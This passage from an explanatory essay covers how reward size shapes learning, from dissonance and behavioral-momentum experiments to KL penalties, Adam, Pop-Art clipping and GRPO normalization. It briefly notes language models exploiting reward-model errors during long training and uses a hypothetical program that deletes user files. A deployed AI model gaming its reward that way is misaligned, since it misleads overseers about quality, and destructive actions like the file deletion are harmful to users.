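Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment is the best-known case in which people who were paid less reported liking a task more. Male students at Stanford spent an hour putting spools on a tray and turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them $1, and others $20, to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. A comparison group was not asked to tell anyone anything. Later, an interviewer asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The average was +1.35 among those paid $1, −0.05 among those paid $20 and −0.45 in the comparison group, with 20 students in each.

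Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify a lie, while students who had lied for $1 could feel more consistent by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Bem later suggested that no discomfort was needed, because people may infer their opinions from their own behaviour and conclude that if they praised a task for only $1, they probably meant it. On either explanation, the effect depends on how a person makes sense of having told the lie. The students were paid once, for the lie, after the tasks were over, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a reward follows the same action hundreds of times.

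Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues reported a much larger test of dissonance theory in 2024, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote essays, some arguing against their own views, and the researchers varied how free participants felt to refuse. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will move further towards the position they argue for. The study did not find this effect, although people who argued against their own views did change their opinions more than people who wrote about something neutral. The study did not vary payment, so it leaves the $1 result untested, but it weakens the theory that made that result seem likely to generalize.

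Researchers also dispute whether payment reduces people's interest in things they already enjoy. In a typical experiment, two groups work on puzzles and only one receives a reward. The experimenter then leaves people alone and records how long they continue without a reward. Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 such experiments in 1999. Expected rewards for working on the task reduced the time people later spent on it by 0.40 standard deviations. Rewards for finishing the task reduced it by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Praise increased the time by 0.33.

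Cameron and Pierce combined 96 experiments in 1994 and found that rewards did not generally reduce people's interest in a task. Interest fell only when people expected a tangible reward and received it simply for taking part. Deci and colleagues objected that this analysis mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and that people cannot lose interest in a task they never found interesting. In 2001 Cameron, Banko and Pierce separated the two kinds of task. Rewards increased interest in dull tasks but reduced it in interesting ones when the reward depended little on how well people performed. Both sides find that interest falls when people expect a tangible reward merely for doing something they enjoy, but they disagree about how far the harm extends beyond that case.

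Most of these experiments compare a reward with no reward, so they provide little evidence about whether $1 leaves more interest than $20. The size of the effect also depends on how interest is measured. Time spent on puzzles after the payments end measures persistence, much as a runway without food does. Deci and colleagues found much smaller reductions in how interesting people said the task was, at 0.15 when the reward was for working on it and 0.17 when it was for finishing it.

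### Behavioral momentum

Research on behavioral momentum supports the opposite conclusion, that richer rewards make behaviour harder to disrupt. Nevin and Grace compare the rate of a response to the speed of a moving body, and its resistance to disruption to the body's mass. Two responses can occur equally often but differ in how well they withstand disruption, just as two bodies moving at the same speed can need different forces to stop them.

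In a representative experiment from 1974, Nevin trained hungry pigeons to peck a key under two alternating signals. The birds received 60 food rewards an hour during one signal and 20 during the other. Nevin then disrupted the pecking by giving them free food in the breaks between signals. Pecking declined under both signals, but on a logarithmic scale it fell about one and a half times as steeply under the signal for 20 rewards. Researchers have found the same pattern with other disruptions, including feeding the birds beforehand, electric shocks and extinction, in which pecking no longer produces food.

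The size of each reward has a similar effect in pigeons. In 1965, Shettleworth and Nevin found that pecking for a larger reward lasted longer after the rewards stopped. Across Nevin's experiments, the ratio of resistance to change between two conditions was roughly the ratio of their reward rates or amounts raised to the power 0.35, so behaviour that earned three times the reward was about 1.5 times as resistant.

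Rewards that a behaviour did not earn can make it more resistant to disruption. In one experiment, pigeons pecked for food on identical schedules under two signals, but one signal also brought free food. The birds pecked more slowly under that signal, as expected if pecking mattered less there, yet their pecking held up better when the researchers disrupted it. Nevin and Grace conclude that resistance depends on all the reward in a situation, while response rate depends on what the response itself earns. Researchers have found the same result in rats, in college students doing a typing task, and in adults with intellectual disabilities sorting objects while a television played.

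Extra rewards for one behaviour can make another, unwanted behaviour more persistent. In a case from 1991, Mace rewarded a child with an intellectual disability for eating properly, and the child stole food less often. But when Mace physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for far longer than in an earlier phase without the extra rewards.

The evidence on reward size is weaker in people. Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, had three students click a mouse to earn either 0.05 or 0.50 Brazilian reais at a time. They then replaced the mouse with a stiff spring-loaded button that took about 70 times as much force. Responding fell about equally for both amounts. Four more students, who received coins or snacks immediately, also showed no effect of size. When the same four worked for rewards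 that differed in frequency, their responding fell less where rewards came more often. With only seven people, a small effect of size could easily have gone undetected.

### When the reward is also a cue

Stopping a reward does two things at once. The action no longer pays, and the food disappears from the situation in which the animal learned to act. Animals tend to respond less when their surroundings change, even if the reward continues, and for an animal used to constant food, an empty box is a large change. Nevin and Grace put both effects into one equation:

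$$\log\frac{B_t}{B_0} = -\,\frac{t\,(c + d\,r)}{r^{a}}$$

B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, Bₜ is the rate after time t without reward, and r is the number of rewards per hour in training. The term rᵃ is the resistance that those rewards built up. The constant c is the effect of the action no longer producing food, and dr is the effect of the missing food, which grows with the amount previously received. The next table uses the values a = 0.35, d = 0.001 and c = 1, which Nevin and Grace estimated from pigeons. The last column leaves out the effect of the missing food, as if a disruption of strength 1 had occurred while rewards continued.

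| Rewards per hour in training | Resistance built up | Speed of decline when reward stops | Speed of decline when reward continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 60 | 4.2 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 8.8 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 4,000 | 18.2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Up to about 500 rewards an hour, richer training slows extinction. Beyond that, losing the food disrupts pecking more than the richer training protects it, and extinction speeds up again. A pigeon that gets food for every peck can earn more than 4,000 rewards an hour, not counting the time it spends eating. Once the food stopped, it would therefore quit pecking sooner than a pigeon trained on 500 an hour, even though its pecking would be harder to disrupt in any other way.

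The upturn is an extrapolation, because Nevin and Grace fitted the equation to nine measurements taken at only two overall rates of reward, 15 and 60 an hour. They point out that the equation can't be quite right, because the disruption from the missing food must wear off, and because animals often respond faster for a while when reward first stops.

*Resistance to extinction, generalization decrement, and conditioned reinforcement* tested the missing-cue idea more directly. Pigeons earned food equally often under two signals, with 2 seconds of access under one and 8 seconds under the other. When the food stopped, the feeder kept moving and lighting up for some birds but not for others. The birds that still had these cues pecked for longer, as the idea predicts. Pecking also lasted longer under the 8-second signal than under the 2-second one. But the working feeder may have been a mild reward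 itself after so many pairings with food.

The momentum results conflict with Hulse's less than they appear to. Most momentum experiments deliver food after unpredictable waits, so the great majority of pecks earn nothing. Hulse's occasionally fed rats were rewarded similarly, and they also persisted longer after larger meals. Larger meals reduced persistence only in rats rewarded on every run, for which the loss of food was abrupt and conspicuous. Species also matters, since pigeons persist longer after large rewards even when every run was rewarded.

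### Liking, persistence and noticing

Hulse's experiment with rats measured how long behaviour continues after rewards stop. On this measure, part of the difference between constant and occasional reward reflects only how soon an animal can tell that something has changed. Disrupting behaviour while rewards continue is a cleaner test of persistence, and in those tests more richly rewarded behaviour usually persists more. The evidence that a smaller reward creates more liking is mainly Festinger and Carlsmith's ratings.

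In studies of what animals will choose or work for, they generally favor larger rewards. The quail that persisted longer for eight females also preferred eight to one. In *Validation and optimisation of a touchscreen progressive ratio test of motivation*, each successive reward required more responses, and rats kept working up to a higher requirement for three pellets than for one. This test measures how much rats value food they are still receiving, so it can't show what attachment would remain after the rewards stop.

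Nevin and Grace argue that preference and resistance to disruption both reflect one underlying strength. Williams and Bell (2000), in *The uncertain domain of resistance to change*, reply that preference and resistance do not match in several experiments, and that resistance also varies with how closely reward depends on the response. If they are right, an animal's persistence at something does not show that it would choose it.

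A rat that abandons the runway early after a large constant reward may still keep much of its attachment and return to the runway most readily. Podlesnik and Shahan (2010), in *Extinction, Relapse, and Behavioral Momentum*, report that the return of an extinguished behaviour also depends on how rich its original rewards were. Likewise, in *Reward magnitude shifts*, the rats that had once had large meals regained their speed fastest.

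## When multiplying every reward changes the trained policy

The views first differ on the effect of a common multiplier, a positive number by which a designer multiplies every reward in training. The multiplier changes nothing if only the ranking of policies matters, but if reward size sets the strength of reinforcement, a multiplier above 1 makes every experience change the agent more. Either can happen in practice, because training code combines rewards with penalties, limits and predictions that may not scale with them.

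### Training with a KL penalty

Developers who train language models often add a KL penalty, and the reference model is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If π(y) is the probability of answer y, π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model and r(y) is its reward, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and β sets how much this costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so the derivative with respect to π(y) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, or

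$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that no other policy does as well.

Multiplying every reward by c has the same effect in this formula as dividing β by c. Suppose a model has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, with rewards one unit apart, and β is 1. The best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time (odds of e to 1). Multiplying the rewards by five raises this to 99.3% (odds of e⁵ to 1). The last column of the table shows the results when the better answer starts with a probability of 1%.

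| Multiplier | Better answer, starting at 50% | Better answer, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 60% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the reference model as a prior belief and the exponential term as evidence about which answers are good. Multiplying the rewards by 5 is then like receiving the same evidence five times. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answer, whatever the multiplier.

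The penalty also affects whether a finished policy reflects the absolute size of rewards. Suppose the agent that finds pellets worth 3 in some mazes and juice worth 6 in others initially fetches the food half the time and otherwise earns nothing. Without a penalty, the best policy always fetches the food, so its choices within each maze do not show that juice earned more. With a β of 1, the best policy fetches pellets with odds of about 20 to 1 and juice with odds of about 400 to 1. If every reward were a tenth as large, it would fetch pellets 57% of the time and juice 65%. Reward size therefore affects the policy even though the two foods never appear in the same maze. The formula does not settle whether an agent offered both would choose the juice, since that depends on how its network generalises.

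Multiplying every reward doesn't change the ideal policy's relative odds of giving answers that earn the same reward. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that if training with a KL penalty converges, answers tied for the highest reward keep their starting odds relative to one another. The model in the earlier example started out using method A 20% of the time and method B 10%, and came to favour A by about 14 to 1 when trained without a penalty. With a penalty and a β of 1, its ideal policy uses A 36% of the time and B 18%. Multiplying the rewards by 5 raises these figures to 66% and 33%, so the model fails far less often but still uses A twice as often as B.

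A real network may be unable to represent the ideal policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in that case, a small β pushes training towards a few correct answers, and larger rewards would do the same. When rewards are large enough, a policy that is correct more often scores higher on the training objective, however far it has moved from the reference model. A model that repeats a single correct answer can therefore score higher than a more varied model that sometimes makes mistakes. The prediction doesn't include an estimate of how large the rewards would have to be.

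Designers often adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). This adjustment cancels the effect of multiplying every reward. In the example with two answers, moving the better answer from 50% to 73% gives a divergence of 0.11. If the rewards were then five times larger, β would have to rise to 5 to keep the divergence at 0.11, and the better answer would be back at 73%.

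### Recipes without the penalty

Many recent recipes for training reasoning models leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025) drops it because a model that learns to reason at length may need to move far from where it started. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing it as common practice and reports that this did not destabilise training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits it because the trained model and the reference model would not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

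Some recent work still uses the penalty, however. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that without a penalty, GRPO collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end, and made more errors as training went on. The penalty in that paper is unusual because it measures the distance from the policy that produced the latest batch of data, so it limits each round of updates without tying the final policy to the starting model.

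A recipe can also keep the penalty and still be unaffected by a multiplier. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a fixed reference model but, like standard GRPO, divides each group's rewards by their spread before applying the penalty. The division cancels the multiplier, so the balance between reward and penalty stays the same. *DAPO* keeps this division, while *Olmo 3* and *Aryabhata 2* drop both the division and the penalty. In those two recipes, a multiplier on the rewards also multiplies the advantages, and its effect on training depends on the optimizer.

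### Rewarding randomness

Some algorithms, mostly in robotics and games, give the agent a bonus for entropy, which measures how random its choices are. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes, this is a KL penalty whose reference policy picks every action equally often. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

$$e^{r(a)/\alpha}$$

where α, called the temperature, is the weight on the entropy bonus. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the temperature.

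Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, used this equivalence to fix the temperature at 1 and tune the reward scale instead. On a simulated four-legged robot, rewards that were too small left the policy almost uniformly random, so it failed to exploit what it had learned. When rewards were too large, the policy learned quickly at first but then became almost deterministic, stopped exploring and got stuck on poor ways of moving. They multiplied rewards by 5 for four of their six robot tasks, and by 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid robot. They describe reward scale as the only setting that needed tuning.

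When Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated the robots, they replaced each random choice with the policy's average action. This removes the leftover randomness, but it cannot supply experience that the agent missed during training. The multiplier therefore affects what the agent learns as well as how random its actions are.

A later version of the algorithm made the multiplier much less important. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), the program automatically adjusts the temperature to keep entropy near a target, which largely removed the need to tune it for each task. This works only while the temperature can change. In *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), a simulated underwater vehicle is trained to follow a pipeline, and the temperature cannot fall below 0.018. Once it reaches that minimum,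 smaller rewards would make the vehicle's choices more random.

### Why the Adam optimizer cancels a multiplier

An optimizer is the part of the training code that turns gradients into parameter changes. With the plain rule used so far, rewards ten times larger produce steps ten times larger. Most large networks instead train with Adam or a close variant, which keeps two running averages for each parameter: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. The change in the parameter is

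$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (The minus sign appears because optimizers reduce a loss, here the negative of the objective.) Multiplying the loss by c multiplies m by c and v by c². The square root of v also grows by a factor of c, so the two cancel. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *ANS*, point out that for a policy network this makes reward scaling irrelevant under Adam and under a similar optimizer, RMSprop.

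In the first lever example, one press for juice raised the probability of pressing for juice from 33% to 40%, or to 91% when every reward was ten times larger. With Adam and the same step size of 0.1, the first press raises it to 38% in both cases. Multiplying every reward by the same number therefore does not strengthen reinforcement with Adam, or even speed up learning. The relative size of rewards still matters, because doubling only the reward for juice does not scale all the gradients by the same factor.

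Adam cancels the multiplier only if it applies to the whole loss. Suppose that for one parameter the reward contributes a gradient of 3 and a KL penalty contributes −2. Halving the rewards changes the total from +1 to −0.5, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction. Adam can rescale the total but cannot restore the original balance between the two terms. The same problem arises with an entropy bonus, or when the policy shares a network with a critic whose loss scales differently with the rewards. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters, does not cause this problem in AdamW, the variant used for *DAPO*, because AdamW applies it separately from the gradient.

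Many programs also cap the length, or norm, of the gradient before it reaches Adam. Suppose the cap is 1 and two batches have gradient norms of 0.5 and 4. The cap reduces the second to 1, so it counts twice as much as the first. If every reward were ten times larger, both would exceed the cap and count equally. If every reward were a tenth as large, neither would reach the cap, and the second would count eight times as much. Multiplying every reward can therefore change how much batches with unusually large gradients influence training relative to ordinary ones.

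The constant ε matters when gradients are very small. If ε is 10⁻⁸ and a parameter's gradient is steady at 10⁻⁶, the step is 99% of its full size. Dividing every reward by 100 reduces the gradient to 10⁻⁸ and the step to half its full size. Steps for parameters with larger gradients would barely shrink, so the update would change in direction as well as length.

Adam cancels a constant multiplier, but it takes time to adjust if the multiplier changes during training. With the usual settings, v averages over about a thousand steps and m over about ten. If a steady gradient suddenly became ten times larger, the steps would grow to about five times their previous size within 20 updates, then shrink back over the next few thousand. A sudden run of large rewards therefore has a temporarily larger effect on the policy's updates.

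### What a critic has to learn

When every reward is ten times larger, a critic's predictions must become ten times larger too. Suppose a critic's prediction is a single parameter that starts at 0, and Adam moves it by about 0.001 per update. The prediction takes about 6,000 updates to reach 6 and about 60,000 to reach 60. Until then, the agent's advantages are computed from a poor baseline. So Adam removes the multiplier's direct effect on the policy's update but can introduce an indirect one through the critic.

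Multiplying rewards can also change the direction of a critic's updates. Suppose the critic predicts 4 and receives targets of 3 and 6. Its errors are −1 and +2, so the first target lowers the prediction and the second raises it. With rewards ten times larger, the targets are 30 and 60, and both raise the prediction. Wu and colleagues make this point to explain why scaling rewards differs from changing the learning rate, which changes the size of each correction but not its sign.

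Researchers tested the effect of multiplying every reward on simulated walking and running robots. When they multiplied the rewards that the critic learned from, they divided its predictions by the same number before passing them to the policy, so any difference in results had to come from how well the critic learned. The multiplier often decided whether an agent learned the task at all. One algorithm, advantage actor-critic, failed to reach a good score on a walking task when they halved the rewards, and many units in its critic had stopped responding to any input. Rewards 5 or 10 times larger usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but very large ones made training unstable.

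Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that searches for a good multiplier during training. It multiplies the rewards by 8 for as long as the score improves, then reduces them in small steps. On the walking task, this raised the average final score of advantage actor-critic from 45 to 1,760. The program also rescales the critic's parameters whenever it changes the multiplier, so the gain does not come from reward size alone.

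### Experiments on reward scale

By 2017, several studies had multiplied rewards by 0.1 to help deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains its policy to choose whatever action its critic rates highest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) tried a range of multipliers on simulated robots, with five runs for each setting. The effects were often large but followed no consistent pattern across tasks. On one running task, the agent failed to learn when the multiplier was below 0.01. Adding layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, changed how the multiplier affected learning. The researchers took this as a sign that the effects came from how deep networks train.

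Five runs are few for such comparisons. In the same study, Henderson and colleagues ran another algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves still differed by a statistically significant amount. A modest difference between two reward scales could therefore easily be noise, though a complete failure to learn is less likely to be.

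More recent experiments also give mixed results. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained agents to adjust a setting of a search algorithm while it ran. The agents learned Q-values, which a network must fit just as a critic fits its targets. Scaling the rewards by the size of the search problem helped at sizes 50 and 100. At size 100, a measure of how often training found good policies rose from 0.05 to 0.29. At sizes 200 and 300, the benefit was slight, and the best results came early in training, before learning diverged.

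*RRC* (2026) varied a reward-scaling factor from 0.05 to 10 while training language models with a GRPO-style algorithm. Performance was stable between 0.05 and 0.5 and gradually declined above 1. The paper attributes the stability to the algorithm's division by the spread of rewards, and the decline to large factors amplifying noise and disrupting that division. The second explanation is doubtful if the factor multiplies the whole reward, because the spread would then scale by the same factor and the division would cancel it, whatever its size. More likely, the factor scaled only part of the reward, which would change the relative size of its parts.

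All these experiments measured performance on the trained task. They are good evidence that a multiplier can determine what an agent manages to learn, but none of them tested whether agents trained with different multipliers would pursue different things in a new situation.

### When training stops early

A multiplier that changes only the speed of learning can still change the result if training ends before the policy settles. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* puts a lower limit on the time a language model needs to raise its average reward by a given amount. The limit grows in proportion to

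$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the rewards for the answers the model gives at the start of training. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c². Dividing every reward by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time 100 times longer, if nothing else changes. The proof assumes very small, plain gradient steps, so it does not rule out that Adam would make up for the smaller rewards.

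Variance can also be low because a reward model barely separates the likely answers, whatever its units. To isolate this effect, the researchers put all their reward models on a common scale, then used each to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a separate, high-quality reward model in place of human judgement.

After one pass through the data, the variance of a reward model's scores correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in the stand-in for human judgement. One reward model agreed perfectly with the stand-in's rankings, but its scores had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five less accurate models. The language model trained with it improved more slowly than those trained with the other five.

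For the first couple of passes, some of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on the stand-in directly. With longer training, their advantage faded, and quality as measured by the stand-in could start to fall as the language model exploited their errors. The best choice of reward model may therefore depend on how long training lasts. Because the researchers equalised the scales, these results concern how much rewards differ between likely answers, and multiplying every reward by the same number may not reproduce them.

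### A different multiplier for each kind of prompt

Multiplying rewards by a different constant for each task leaves the best policy for each task unchanged, but it can change what a shared network learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), for example, the prompt sets a confidence target p, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above p. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −p/(1 − p). The penalty for a mistake is 1 at a target of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. If the algorithm does not divide by the spread of rewards, mistakes on the 99% prompts can dominate training.

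Multiplying the rewards on each prompt by 1 − p helps because no penalty can then exceed 1. The expected reward for answering becomes q − p, where q is the chance of being right, so the model should still answer exactly when q is above p. The multiplication changes only the balance between prompts. Multiplying one agent's rewards had a similar effect in Humphrys's house robot. Multiplying the rewards on all prompts by 10 would not help, since it would enlarge all the updates equally.

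The table groups the main training setups by how multiplying every reward by the same number affects them. Except where noted, it assumes nothing else in the training code rescales the rewards.

| Training setup | Effect of a common multiplier |
|---|---|
| Fixed KL penalty or entropy bonus | Changes the best policy |
| KL penalty or entropy bonus adjusted to a target | Cancels, unless the adjustment reaches a limit |
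| Small plain gradient steps, no penalty or critic | Changes only the speed |
| Large plain gradient steps from samples | Changes the speed and can change which action wins |
| Adam on the policy loss alone | Cancels, unless gradients are tiny or a cap on their norm applies |
| A critic that must fit the rewards | Can change how well the agent learns |
| Rewards divided by their spread within a group | Cancels before it reaches the update |

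## How normalization and clipping change what is reinforced

Multiplying every reward by the same number preserves their relative sizes, but clipping and normalization don't. Reward clipping limits rewards to a fixed range, so two very different outcomes can earn the same reward. Advantage normalization divides each advantage by the spread of rewards, which varies from prompt to prompt, so the same reward can affect training much more on one prompt than on another.

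### Atari agents with clipped rewards

In 2015 Mnih and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate Q-values, to play a range of Atari video games. They wanted the same settings to work for every game, but the games keep score on very different scales, so they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. This changes nothing in Pong, where every point is already worth 1 or −1. It matters a great deal in Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100, but each earns 1 after clipping (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*).

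With clipped rewards, an agent should prefer a route with two pellets to a route with one ghost, because the pellets give a total reward of 2 and the ghost gives 1. The game's scoring makes the ghost worth at least twice as much as the two pellets together. Clipping therefore changes the best policy from one that scores the most points to one that collects the largest number of rewards.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. A deep Q-network learns from targets, each of which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. Pop-Art keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the targets, and trains the network to predict the normalized target

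$$\tilde Y = \frac{Y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If μ is 50 and σ is 25, targets of 25 and 100 become −1 and 2. The agent converts its predictions back into points before it chooses an action, so a ghost is still worth more than a pellet. Whenever μ or σ changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer to keep the predictions in points the same.

Pop-Art made the size of updates far more uniform across games. With raw rewards, the typical gradient norm varied by a factor of more than a million across 95% of the games. Clipping reduced this factor to nearly 10,000, and Pop-Art to less than 100. The next table compares final scores, in the games' own points, for six of the 57 games.

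| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

The two agents also played differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts. In Time Pilot, the clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ignored the mothership. The Pop-Art agent quickly shot the mothership, which earned many points and advanced it to the next level, but it scored less than the clipped agent in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this lower score to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents plan only about a dozen seconds ahead.

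This is good evidence that the relative size of rewards can change what an agent pursues, at least in the game it trained on. The scores are harder to interpret because the original agents, unlike the Pop-Art agent, also clipped their prediction errors, so the comparison changed several things at once. In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored slightly less than random play, which looks more like a failure to learn than a different goal. Overall, the Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games.

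Clipping may do well on Atari because of how the games are designed. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) argues that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, happens to be a good strategy in many of them. In its experiments, clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the alternatives.

Normalization matters more when one network has to learn many games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single agent on all 57 games. With Pop-Art's adaptive normalization, the agent's median score was 110% of the human level with clipped rewards and 101% with unclipped ones. Without it, the medians were about 60% and close to zero. Raw scores give games with large rewards much more influence over the shared network, and Pop-Art removes this advantage while preserving the relative size of rewards within each game.

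Adaptive normalization does not always cancel the effect of multiplying every reward by the same number. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), agents played a simple game called Catch with every reward multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. With rewards 1,000 times larger, ordinary advantage actor-critic scored 0.002, while the version with Pop-Art, an adaptive normalization method, scored 0.996. With rewards 1,000 times smaller, neither version learned the game.

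### Dividing by the spread within a group

As in the lever example, dividing by the spread makes GRPO immune to a common multiplier c, which cancels from the group's mean r̄ and standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{c\,r_i - c\,\bar r}{c\,\sigma} = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Programs usually add a small constant to σ, so the cancellation fails only for extremely small rewards.

If a prompt has only two possible rewards, normalization also cancels their relative size. Suppose three of eight answers are correct. The correct answers have an advantage of 1.29 and the incorrect ones −0.77, whether the rewards are 1 and 0, 1 and −10, or 500 and 499. Raising the penalty for every wrong answer from 1 to 10 therefore doesn't change the advantages. Setting the reward for a correct answer to 10 on one prompt and 1 on the others doesn't make that prompt more important either. In this respect GRPO resembles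 range adaptation in people, which also puts outcomes from different contexts on a common scale.

In a group of two answers, normalization gives the better one an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or 100. Vojnovic and Yun (2025) note that GRPO then learns from pairwise comparisons. They also show that normalization changes the policy GRPO settles on when it includes a KL penalty. Ordinary training with that penalty produces a policy that weights answers by the exponential of their reward, but GRPO produces a different weighting.

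### How the division weights prompts

Although the division removes the scale of the rewards, it introduces a different weight for each prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one earns 0, and the model answers correctly with probability p. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average update follows ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With it, the average update is

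$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

The equality holds because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts, whereas a plain policy gradient maximises the average of p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same objective and notes that this objective describes an idealised version of the algorithm, which uses each prompt's true mean and standard deviation. Real GRPO estimates both from a few answers.

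The difference matters most for very hard and very easy prompts. In the ideal case, their weight grows without limit as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. In a small group, however, the answers to most such prompts are all wrong or all right, which makes every advantage zero. The next table uses Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups, with groups of eight. A plain policy gradient has a weight of 1 at every success rate.

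| Success rate | Ideal weight | Weight with groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 10.1 | 2.6 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

In the ideal case, a one-point improvement counts five times as much at a success rate of 1% as at 50%, but with groups of eight it counts only 1.4 times as much.

The objective doesn't change the best policy for a single prompt, because 2 arcsin √p always rises with the success rate p. The same is true for many prompts if the model can learn to solve them all. The objective matters when the model can do better on one prompt only by doing less well on another. Suppose the model could raise its success rate either from 50% to 65% on one prompt or from 90% to 99% on another. A plain policy gradient would favour the 15-point gain. The ideal GRPO objective would favour the 9-point gain, which increases it by 0.44, compared with 0.30 for the 15-point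 gain.

Liu and colleagues (2025) call this weighting a difficulty bias, and their variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any objective over the plain success rate, but they expect the best choice to depend on the task. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that the choice of prompts affects the objective too. If the training program samples hard prompts twice as often, they count twice as much, whatever the algorithm does with their rewards.

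### One very bad answer in a group of eight

Once a prompt has three or more possible rewards, their relative size matters again. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one task. Three work and earn 1, four fail harmlessly and earn 0, and one deletes the user's files and earns −10. The mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 3.48. The table shows the advantages for this group and for three other values of the last reward.

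| Reward for the last program | Working programs | Harmless failures | Last program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| −1 | +1.13 | −0.38 | −1.89 |
| −10 | +0.54 | +0.25 | −2.62 |
| −100 | +0.40 | +0.37 | −2.65 |

With a penalty of 10, the four harmless failures have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. This happens because their reward of 0 is above the mean of −0.875. Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, would also reinforce them, with an advantage of 0.875.

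Dividing by the group's standard deviation limits how strongly the penalty affects the program that incurred it. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65, in size. Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 therefore hardly changes the destructive program's advantage. But it shrinks the gap between working programs and harmless failures from 0.29 to 0.03, so training on this group barely favors success over harmless failure. Without the division, the destructive program's advantage would fall from −9.1 to −88, and the gap would stay at 1.

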